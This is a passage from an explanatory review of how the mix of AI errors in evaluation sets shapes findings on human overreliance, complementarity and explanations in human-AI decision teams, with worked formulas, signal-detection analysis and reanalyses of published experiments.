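# How the mix of model errors in an evaluation set shapes conclusions about human-AI teams

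## What an error mix is and how human-AI teams are tested

In this research, a human-AI team is usually one person who makes decisions with advice from an AI system, such as a doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis or a reader who sees a guess at whether a hotel review is fake. Researchers test such teams by giving people a series of questions along with the AI's answers, some of which are wrong. They must decide how many answers are wrong, what kinds of mistakes they are, and where in the series they fall. These choices make up the study's *error mix*. People usually do better on questions where the AI is right than on questions where it is wrong, so the overall result depends partly on how many of each the researchers include, and a finding from one mix may not hold under another.

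### A single trial

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), online participants answer 30 problems per session with help from an AI. One problem asks whether it takes three or four basic units of information in a DNA molecule to encode a single amino acid. The participant picks an answer and rates their own confidence. They then see the AI's answer ("three", with a stated confidence of 85%) and give a final answer, which may differ from their first. The screen then shows the correct answer, three, and the participant reports how much they trust the AI.

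The AI in this experiment was simulated. For each question, the researchers drew a confidence figure at random and made the advice correct with that probability. Across the question sets, the advice was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version whose stated confidence was too high. People working alone answered 67% correctly.

Most recent studies of reliance ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 did this and four showed the advice with the question (some did both). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, for example, asked people to find the exit of a maze with the AI's suggestion already on the screen. Showing the advice immediately is closer to how many products work and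 does not make people commit to an answer first, but researchers then do not know what each person would have answered alone. When the final answer matches the AI's, the person may have followed the advice or reached the same answer independently.

### What counts as overreliance

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* commonly means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says the literature does not define the term well. Researchers also measure overreliance inconsistently, in at least three ways.

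Vasconcelos and colleagues count how often the person agrees with the AI across all trials in which the AI is wrong. This method doesn't require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but it also counts agreement that comes from guessing. Someone who guesses between two options will agree with wrong advice half the time. This is one reason the researchers chose mazes with four exits, where guessing leads to agreement only 25% of the time.

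Another way is to count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, do this using only trials in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. They exclude trials in which the first answer and the advice agree, because they can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. They also see an ethical difference between a person who gives up a right answer because of the AI and one who could not have solved the problem anyway.

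The remaining measure needs a comparison group. Researchers take the items the AI gets wrong and check whether people who see its advice score lower on them than people who don't. Both groups must judge the same items, because items that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people who never saw the model's prediction were correct on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. A researcher who compared assisted people on the AI-wrong images with unassisted people on all images would mistake ordinary difficulty for harm done by the advice.

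To illustrate the disagreement, suppose six questions each have four options, the right answer is always A, and the AI always recommends B.

| Question | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Another person, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | B | B | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | D |
| 4 | A | B | B | A |
| 5 | C | B | A | B |
| 6 | A | B | A | A |

The final answer agrees with the wrong advice on four of the six questions, so overreliance is 67%. Schemmer and colleagues' measure includes only questions 4 and 6, where the person's first answer was right. The person switched to the wrong advice on one of them, so overreliance by that measure is 50%. The comparison with unassisted people shows no overreliance, because the person gets two of the six questions right with or without AI. Srinivasan and Thomason's measure gives 33%, because it includes every AI-wrong trial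 in which the first answer differs from the advice, even if that answer was wrong, and this adds question 5.

Real data show the same divergence. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* covers experiments in which people could consult a chatbot. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Accuracy fell to roughly 31% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with about 46% for people working alone. The harm looks severe when measured by the 80% follow rate but moderate when measured by the 15-point loss in accuracy. Both figures can be true because people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong anyway.

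Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides the number of harmful switches by the number of trials in which the person and the AI at first disagreed, including those where the AI was right. This rate falls when researchers include fewer AI errors, even if people treat each wrong answer just as before.

### Complementarity and pooled scores

A team achieves *complementarity* when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that a sensible developer would apply this standard, since otherwise the developer could leave out one of the partners. Schemmer and colleagues even define reliance as appropriate if the team achieves complementarity.

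How high that bar stands depends on the items. The model in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but they picked the reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. Participants scored about 55% unaided. The team therefore had to beat 55%, and on the model's usual run of reviews it would have had to beat 86%. (It did not clearly beat even the lower figure.)

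Scores that pool right and wrong advice also depend on the mix. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) predicted that explanations in words would increase appropriate reliance, and on its combined measure they did. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper cautions against taking these results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. With more wrong advice in the set, the combined gain would have been smaller.

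### Rate, kind and order

The *error rate* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and it varies a lot between studies. Schemmer and colleagues' participants got wrong advice on half of the reviews (eight of sixteen). In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency trauma care, a quarter of the recommendations clinicians received were wrong (three of twelve). In the maze experiments, the AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes (six of thirty).

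Two studies with the same error rate can differ in the kind of error. The trauma researchers placed their wrong recommendations on borderline cases so that the mistakes would look realistic, which presumably also made them harder to catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a pattern by training one version of a disease-screening tool on data with too many cases of dengue fever, which tilted its advice towards dengue. It can also matter whether the AI overlooks something or raises a false alarm. One experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) compared a perfect detector with one that missed people and one that both missed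 people and reported people who were not there.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn, from random errors, which have none. They argue that if all errors were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to follow whichever partner is more accurate on average and ignore individual cases. This holds for questions beyond the person's knowledge, where an experiment full of random errors leaves people little to detect. But people can catch even random errors on questions they can answer themselves. Someone who knows that three units encode an amino acid will catch a wrong "four" whatever produced it.

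The order of the errors matters if people change their minds about the AI as they go. Srinivasan and Thomason, who told participants after every question whether the AI had been right, found that doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. People are therefore likely to be less watchful when an error follows a long run of good advice than when it follows another error. Von Felten and colleagues cite earlier work in which good first impressions of an AI led to more overreliance. To address this, Vasconcelos and colleagues randomised the positions of the errors and gave no feedback during the main task. Randomising keeps any one order from determining the average result, though each participant still sees the errors in a particular order.

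### Why researchers raise the error rate

An experimenter who used a good model's own error rate would see very few errors. The trauma study had 35 participants who each received three wrong recommendations, which yielded only about a hundred decisions made after wrong advice. An error rate of 5% would have yielded about twenty, too few to say much about overreliance. The researchers also warn that clinicians would stop trusting a system that made too many mistakes. They settled on 75% accuracy as a compromise, partly because earlier studies had used it.

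Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, depends here far more on the number of trials with wrong advice than on the total number of trials. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) aimed to recruit 250 participants because that was enough to detect a 10% drop in diagnostic accuracy under inaccurate advice, but it measured that drop on just three cases. Wrong answers can also account for most of the variation. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested different types of explanation, but whether the AI's answer was correct had more effect than explanation type on people's performance, and even on how good they found the explanations.

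Bansal and colleagues also wanted to leave people room to improve on the AI, so they selected items on which it was about as accurate as people. They had found that in nearly all earlier studies where explanations raised team accuracy, the AI alone would have done better than the team. In one, people spotted deceptive reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%. Under those conditions, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise the team's score, whether or not it helps them judge. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly set their simulated AI's accuracy at 80%, near the 83.5% that people had reached in pilot tests.

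This design works well for testing whether people can tell right advice from wrong. It is less good for predicting results with a system much more accurate than its users, where agreeing more often improves team performance. An explanation that doesn't help when the human and AI are equally accurate may raise the team's score when the AI is much more accurate, and the two results need not conflict.

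Some researchers go further and use an AI that is usually wrong on the questions they ask, as in the experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The researchers chose this model so that nobody could explain a loss of judgment as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The argument is only partly convincing, because participants who do not know that the model is bad at these questions may reasonably expect it to be as good as the chatbots they use elsewhere.

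Raising the error rate also makes it awkward to tell participants how accurate the AI is, since the model's usual figure no longer describes what they will see. Neither Schemmer and colleagues nor the trauma researchers gave participants a figure. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) did not have this problem, because the AI was right 85% of the time both in the full dataset and on the experiment's images, so participants could learn the true number.

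### The same choice in scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI models, judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. In a typical experiment, a judge gets a question that is hard to answer unaided and reads an AI's case for one answer or, in a debate, two AIs' cases for opposing answers. The researchers measure how often the judge ends up right. If the AI nearly always argues for the correct answer, a judge who believes everything will score close to 100%, and the method will look excellent even though the judge caught no errors. The same judge scores 50% if the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. A realistic error rate is harder to determine for scalable oversight, because the methods are for future systems whose errors nobody has been able to count.

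## The arithmetic linking error rate to team accuracy and reliance

Suppose a person judges 100 items with AI advice, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. The person answers correctly on 90% of the items where the AI is right and on 40% of those where it is wrong. That makes 72 correct answers out of 80 and 8 out of 20, for a score of 80%. Write e for the error rate, q1 for accuracy when the AI is right and q0 for accuracy when the AI is wrong. Then:

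team accuracy = (1 − e) × q1 + e × q0

The formula holds for any number of answer options, because every item belongs to one group or the other.

An explanation, a warning or a new interface may change q1, q0 or both. With Δ standing for the change in each:

effect on team accuracy = (1 − e) × Δq1 + e × Δq0

Suppose an explanation makes people more sceptical of the model's advice. They now reject some good advice, which lowers q1 by 4 points, from 90% to 86%, but they also reject more bad advice, which raises q0 by 12 points, from 40% to 52%.

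| Error rate | Team without explanation | Team with explanation | Effect (points) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 69.0% | +4.0 | 50% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 | 75% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 82.6% | −2.4 | 90% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 84.3% | −3.2 | 95% |

People behave identically in every row. A researcher who made the AI wrong half the time would recommend the explanation, and one who used an AI with a 10% error rate would advise against it. The *break-even error rate*, where the effect changes sign, is:

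break-even rate = −Δq1 / (Δq0 − Δq1)

Here the break-even rate is 4/16, or 25%. A break-even rate between 0 and 100% exists only when the changes in q1 and q0 have opposite signs. If an explanation improves both q1 and q0, it helps at every error rate, and the mix affects only the size of the benefit.

Complementarity also depends on the error rate. The team beats the AI when people correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, that is, when e × q0 exceeds (1 − e) × (1 − q1). Without the explanation, this happens only above an error rate of 20%, so the same people do better than the AI in the top two rows and worse in the bottom two.

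*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels with one form of AI assistance were 7.3 points more accurate where the AI was right and 16.1 points less accurate where it was wrong. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy differed by less than a point.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, the tie-break method was 4.45 points more accurate overall. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The two methods would therefore break even at an AI error rate of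 about 47%, twice the 23% error rate of the AI systems in the data. The tie-break method would keep its advantage with a considerably worse AI, but it would be slightly less accurate than the usual arrangement in a set where the AI was wrong half the time.

### When people simply agree more

Some explanations may make people agree with the AI more often without helping them judge its advice. Suppose agreement rises by d points on all items, whether the AI is right or wrong. In a task with two possible answers, agreeing with right advice is always correct and agreeing with wrong advice is always incorrect. So q1 rises by d, q0 falls by d, and the effect on accuracy is:

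(1 − e) × d − e × d = d × (1 − 2e)

If d is 10 points, accuracy rises by 9 points at an error rate of 5%, by 6 points at 20%, and not at all at 50%. When the model is wrong on half the cases, as in the hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues used, people could become much more credulous without any effect on their overall score. Reporting q1 and q0 separately would reveal the change.

The cancellation at 50% assumes two answer options. With four, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer among the other three. If they guess, only a third of the rejections that the explanation prevents would have led to the right answer, so q0 falls by d/3 instead of d. The break-even error rate is then 75%, and a set on which the model is wrong half the time would still show a gain of d/3.

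### How reliance limits accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated what accuracy is possible on two-answer tasks when a person sees the AI's advice and follows it a given share of the time, overriding it otherwise. In their example, the AI is right on seven of ten decisions, and the person follows it on seven. If the person follows all the right advice and overrides all the wrong advice, they score 100%. If they override right advice all three times, they score 40%. Someone who chose which seven to follow at random would score 58% on average.

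More generally, let A be the share of advice the person follows. The lowest possible accuracy is the distance between A and e, and the highest is 100% minus the distance between A and the AI's accuracy. A perfect score therefore requires following the AI exactly as often as it is right. At any given level of agreement, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most 2e. With an AI that is 95% accurate, this gap is at most 10 points, so even a large difference in how well people choose which advice to follow can change their accuracy only a little.

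These limits also rule out complementarity for people who override the AI too often. Someone who follows the AI on less than 1 − 2e of the items cannot beat it. If the AI is 90% accurate, the threshold is 80%. A person who overrides 20 answers out of 100 can at best correct all ten errors, but the other ten overrides replace correct answers with wrong ones and cancel the gain. With an AI that is 70% accurate, the person can override up to 60% of its answers before complementarity becomes impossible. People who distrust the AI can therefore override it much more often and still have a chance of beating it when a study includes many AI errors.

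Equal accuracy can also come from opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations used with an AI that is 70% accurate, each of which raises a person's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, the person follows 30% of the advice, all of it right. With the other, the person follows 90%, and every override is a mistake. The cautious person is correct in 43% of the cases the AI gets right (q1) and 100% of those it gets wrong (q0), while the trusting person's rates are 86% and 0%. If these rates stayed the same with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the cautious person would score 49% and the trusting one 77%. At an error rate of 50%, the cautious person would score 71% and the trusting one 43%.

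Many papers do not report q1 and q0, but in two-answer tasks readers can often recover them. The share of all items on which people follow right advice equals (A + team accuracy − e)/2, and readers can get the remaining shares by subtraction. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was 67.4% accurate, people followed it 85.9% of the time and the team scored 61.5%. By their figures, people overrode about 15% of the right advice and 13% of the wrong advice, so they chose what to override no better than random.

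In small evaluation sets, people who cannot tell good advice from bad sometimes beat the AI by luck. In the ten-decision example, someone who follows seven recommendations chosen at random has an 18% chance of beating the AI. Someone who follows nine has a 30% chance, because one correct override is enough.

### Relying too much and choosing badly

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate and nothing on the screen helps the person tell which answers are wrong. The best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 95% accuracy. Following a random 95% of the advice, to match the AI's accuracy, would give only 90.5%. Yet a study that measures overreliance as the share of wrong advice people accept would report 100% for the best policy. Schoeffer and colleagues would also call this policy overreliance, because they use the term for following the AI more often than it is right.

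*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition does not distinguish between following the AI too often overall and following it about the right number of times but on the wrong items. The paper also points out that this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a team does worse than the AI alone, its members seem to rely on the AI too little, but researchers who examine the team's wrong answers often find that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice.

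Guo and colleagues' alternative starts from cases where the person's own first answer differs from the AI's. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, and anything above it is overreliance. In the 95% example, the appropriate level is 100%, so the person who accepts every AI answer does not overrely.

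An example with 100 disagreements on two-answer questions illustrates how the framework divides up the losses. Someone who used the available information carefully would see that the AI has a 90% chance of being right in 60 of the disagreements and a 25% chance in the other 40.

- Always following the AI gives an expected 64 correct answers. Always keeping one's own answer gives 36. The *rational baseline* is the better of these, 64.
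- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 strong cases and not in the 40 weak ones, for an expected 54 + 30 = 84. This is the *rational benchmark*.
- A real participant follows the AI 70 times, in 50 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, and can expect 66.
- An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 70 times would choose all 60 strong cases and 10 weak ones, for an expected 79.

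The participant falls 18 answers short of the benchmark. Five of those are *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI 70 times instead of 60. The other 13 are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling this participant to trust the AI less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the law-school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to overrely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the main benchmark calculation treats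 patterns in the study's own data as if they were known in advance, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would perform. A more conservative calculation led to the same conclusions.

The reanalysis also covered the deceptive-review experiment in which the AI far outperformed people. In that experiment, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline because a person's own answer rarely added anything to the AI's. Guo and colleagues consider that design poorly suited to studying complementarity.

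The split between the two losses becomes misleading when someone accepts all the advice. There is only one way to accept everything, so an ideal decision-maker with the same reliance level would get the same score, and discrimination loss is zero by definition. If the screen contains clues to the AI's mistakes but the person cannot recognize them, accepting everything may still be that person's best policy. Yet under the framework, the whole shortfall counts as overreliance. This situation is likely to be common when the AI is very accurate.

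### The ideal reviewer and rare errors

*Signal detection theory* is a standard way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer over the other. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of judging whether a face is angry. Angry faces tend to scowl more, but some calm faces scowl too, so the judge must decide how much scowling counts as anger. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs for mistakes and unfairness.

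A reviewer judges AI answers by how suspicious they look. Wrong answers look more suspicious than right ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"). A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The reviewer rejects answers whose suspiciousness reaches a threshold called the *criterion*. With a lower criterion, the reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more right answers.

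The best criterion depends on how common errors are. When they are rare, even a fairly suspicious answer is probably right, so rejecting it will usually be a mistake. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule in a proposal for testing how well people work with AI. If correct decisions carry no separate reward, a reviewer should reject an answer when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, where:

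β = (1 − e)/e × (cost of rejecting a right answer)/(cost of missing an error)

With equal costs, β is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 19 when 5% are wrong. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, the ideal reviewer's catch rate is Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′), and the share of right answers rejected is Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′). Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and ln is the natural logarithm.

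The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, first with missed errors and wrongly rejected answers weighted equally, then with a missed error weighted 19 times as heavily.

| Error rate | Errors caught, equal costs | Right answers rejected, equal costs | Errors caught, misses cost 19 times more | Right answers rejected, misses cost 19 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 99.7% | 89% |
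| 20% | 43% | 5% | 96% | 61% |
| 10% | 24% | 1% | 89% | 40% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% | 77% | 23% |

If missing an error and rejecting a right answer are equally bad, the catch rate falls from 77% to 11% as the error rate falls from 50% to 5%. Measured overreliance rises from 23% to 89%, although the reviewer is just as skilled and still makes the best possible decisions. In 1,000 answers with a 5% error rate, this reviewer catches about 6 of the 50 errors and rejects about 3 right answers. If the reviewer kept the criterion that was ideal at a 50% error rate, they would catch 39 errors but also reject 215 right answers, and accuracy would drop from 95% to 77%.

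If missing an error is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting an answer, the ideal reviewer at a 5% error rate again catches 77% of errors, even though this means wrongly rejecting 215 answers. Experiments that pay participants the same bonus for every correct answer, however, make both mistakes cost the same. In a hospital, missing a tumour may be far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. A study with realistic errors but equal payments could therefore find much lower catch rates than one would want, or perhaps see, in practice.

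The ideal reviewer also knows the error rate, while participants who receive neither the figure nor feedback have to guess it. Peh and colleagues define overreliance as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, a low catch rate is not enough to show overreliance, because a researcher also needs to know how often participants rejected right answers, how common errors were and how serious each mistake was.

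Berger and colleagues used signal detection to examine how people respond when the AI disagrees with them. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, though they come only from disagreements, which may be harder cases than average. People were also reluctant to change their minds, even though the AI was usually more accurate than they were. For the deceptive reviews, where the AI had its largest advantage, Berger and colleagues estimate that accepting more advice would have matched or beaten the tie-break method, even if people got no better at telling good advice from bad. The same reluctance would reduce accuracy much less if the AI were wrong more often.

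### How many errors a study needs

A study in which 100 people each judge 30 items produces 3,000 decisions. If the AI is wrong half the time, 1,500 of those decisions can be used to measure overreliance. If it is wrong 5% of the time, only 150 can. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If people catch about half of the AI's errors, the standard error of that catch rate is about 1.3 points with 1,500 decisions and 4.1 points with 150, roughly three times as large.

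Comparing groups is even harder. Suppose half the participants see the invented explanation that raises q0 by 12 points. By the usual statistical standard, the study would almost certainly detect the improvement at an error rate of 50%, but would have about a 30% chance at 5%. A researcher could easily conclude that the explanation doesn't help people catch errors when the study was too small to show that it does.

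This explains much of the appeal of adding errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested lending advice from a model that was 85% accurate. At that rate, a set of 12 loan applications would contain about two wrong recommendations, but the study included four, two that wrongly favoured a loan and two that wrongly opposed one.

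The figures above also assume that every decision is independent, which is too optimistic. Some people are more careful than others, so 15 decisions by one person carry less information than one decision each by 15 people. Items also differ, and if all 100 participants see the same 30 items, an error rate of 5% means that the 150 or so decisions about AI mistakes concern only one or two different mistakes. If the catch rates for individual mistakes have a standard deviation of 20 points, this variation alone adds a standard error of about 5 points with 15 different mistakes and 14 points with two. Recruiting more participants does not reduce this error. Giving participants different items helps, but if the AI's mistakes fall at random, about a fifth of participants will see none.

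Estimates for individuals are affected most, because someone who sees two errors can only have a catch rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and d′ is infinite at 0% and 100%. Peh and colleagues describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so that catching two out of two becomes 83%. The correction makes d′ possible to calculate but adds no information, and they recommend estimating d′ across several tasks. They also cite research on performance tests in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they were given.

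When the model's error rate is low, a study can predict a team's overall accuracy quite precisely while revealing very little about how the team handles the model's mistakes. At a 5% error rate, an uncertainty of 4.1 points in q0 adds only 0.2 points to the uncertainty in the team's score.

### Reweighting to another error rate

A researcher can include many errors to measure q0 well and then calculate what the overall result would be with fewer of them. This calculation, called *reweighting*, uses q1 and q0 from the study but puts a different e into the formula for team accuracy, as in the first table in this section. If the researcher had run only the half-wrong version and found a gain of 4 points, they could have used reweighting to predict a loss of 3.2 points at an error rate of 5%.

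The calculation is reliable only if its main assumption holds, that q1 and q0 stay the same when e changes. One reason they could change is that the items differ. A more accurate model may no longer make a weaker model's obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors would be harder to catch and q0 would be lower. The assumption is safer when researchers keep the same model and include a random sample of its errors than when they choose errors for their realism or invent new ones.

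People may also rely on advice differently when the AI's accuracy changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to follow strong AI systems too much and weak ones too little. The ideal reviewer shows how inaccurate reweighting could then be. When half the AI's answers in the set are wrong and both kinds of reviewer mistake matter equally, this reviewer's q1 and q0 are both 77%. Reweighting to an error rate of 5% predicts that the reviewer will still be 77% accurate and catch 77% of errors, but after adjusting the criterion, the reviewer would be 95% accurate and catch only 11%.

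Reweighting the difference between two conditions cancels only shifts that affect both equally, and the ideal reviewer's gains also change with the error rate. Suppose a better explanation raises d′ from 1.5 to 2. In a half-wrong set, q1 and q0 both rise by about 7 points, so reweighting predicts a 7-point gain in accuracy at every error rate. At a 5% error rate, accuracy actually rises by only 0.7 points, because accepting nearly everything already worked well, while the catch rate rises by 21 points, from 11% to 32%. An explanation that improves both q1 and q0 in the half-wrong set therefore still helps at 5% in this example, but reweighting the half-wrong results overstates the gain in accuracy and understates the gain in catch rate.

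Some results depend less on the assumption than others. Berger and colleagues calculated the accuracy of their tie-break method from judgments by people who had not seen the AI's advice, so the AI's error rate could not have affected how much those people trusted it, though it could have affected people who did see the advice. Participants in a short experiment without feedback may also have little reason to adjust their trust. Reweighting would then be fairly accurate for another short experiment, but less accurate for a workplace where people learn over months how often the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested how much people adjust by varying the AI's error rate and by making the targets of a search rare.

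## Overreliance and explanation experiments with one fixed error rate

Much of what researchers believe about overreliance comes from experiments that each used a single error rate. In these experiments, researchers have repeatedly found that people accept wrong advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone, and that explaining the advice often makes people agree with it more, whether or not it is right.

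### Explanations that make people agree more

Bansal and colleagues ran the experiment that much later work responds to. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 test questions. People working alone in pilot studies scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the test questions, so people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for the test questions, a short written argument.

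Every assisted group did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations did not reliably improve scores. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% with explanations added. Explanations raised accuracy where the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and test questions, lowered it where the AI was wrong.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5% where the AI was wrong, although its error rate was 16%, the same as on the beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to rely on the AI less. If so, the kind of error determined whether explanations did harm. The order of the reviews may also have mattered, because everyone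 given the same set saw them in the same order.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a language model. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means being specific and crediting effort rather than ability. Each participant judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict, and further sets in which GPT-4 also gave written reasoning, highlighted parts of the response, or did both. GPT-4 was wrong on four of every 20 responses. Without AI, participants were right about 70% of the time.

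When shown only GPT-4's verdict, participants were right on 83% of the items it judged correctly and 29% of those it got wrong. With written reasoning, the figures were 86% and 23%. Across the conditions, written reasoning significantly affected accuracy on both kinds of item, but not overall accuracy, because the two changes largely offset each other. Highlighting alone had no statistically significant effect on either kind of item.

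Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer as overreliance when the AI was also wrong, but people who saw no AI advice still got 53% of these items wrong. Seeing GPT-4's verdict raised the error rate to 71%, so the advice accounts for about 18 percentage points.

The title of the paper refers to a paradox of expertise: the tutors did worse with AI than the online participants did. Tutors overrode GPT-4 more often, which helped them on its mistakes and hurt them elsewhere. Averaged over the four kinds of AI assistance, tutors were right on 82% of AI-right items and 30% of AI-wrong items, compared with 89% and 20% for the others. At the experiment's error rate of 20%, that put the tutors about four points behind. In a set where GPT-4 was wrong half the time, the same behaviour would have put them slightly ahead, by 56% to 55%. (The tutors were no better than the others without AI, so it is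 also doubtful that the comparison says much about expertise.)

The experiment used GPT-4's own errors but in a different mix. GPT-4 was right on 88% of the full collection of 216 responses, compared with 80% of those in the experiment. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly approved about 18 of the 216 and wrongly rejected about seven. Participants instead saw three wrong rejections for each wrong approval, if the paper uses "false negative" in its usual sense. Chen and colleagues also made sure that GPT-4 was right on the first five items in every condition, to stop participants losing confidence in it. That probably encouraged participants to accept its later errors.

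### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a long argument to verify an answer might as well work out the answer themselves or accept the AI's. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

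Their maze experiments tested this, with 340 people in the first study. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the exit that the AI recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, explanations did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong advice. On 50 by 50 mazes, people accepted wrong advice less often when they had explanations, and an exploratory analysis found that explanations also raised overall accuracy. People in the 50 by 50 condition saw half as many mazes as the others, so each of them saw three AI errors instead of six.

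The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with a written list of moves ("left, up, right..."), people accepted as much wrong advice as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. That result is based on about 45 decisions.

A highlighted path through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it can confirm a right answer or find the flaw in a wrong one. Highlighted words in a review only indicate what influenced the AI. An explanation like the maze path could therefore improve accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and so help at every error rate. The maze results are consistent with this, but they come from an AI whose mistakes were all visible in its explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that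 real systems don't provide such ideal explanations.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried changing how people received the AI's advice. They borrowed *cognitive forcing functions* from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose which of about ten ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement. People without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 42% of the time, while the simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

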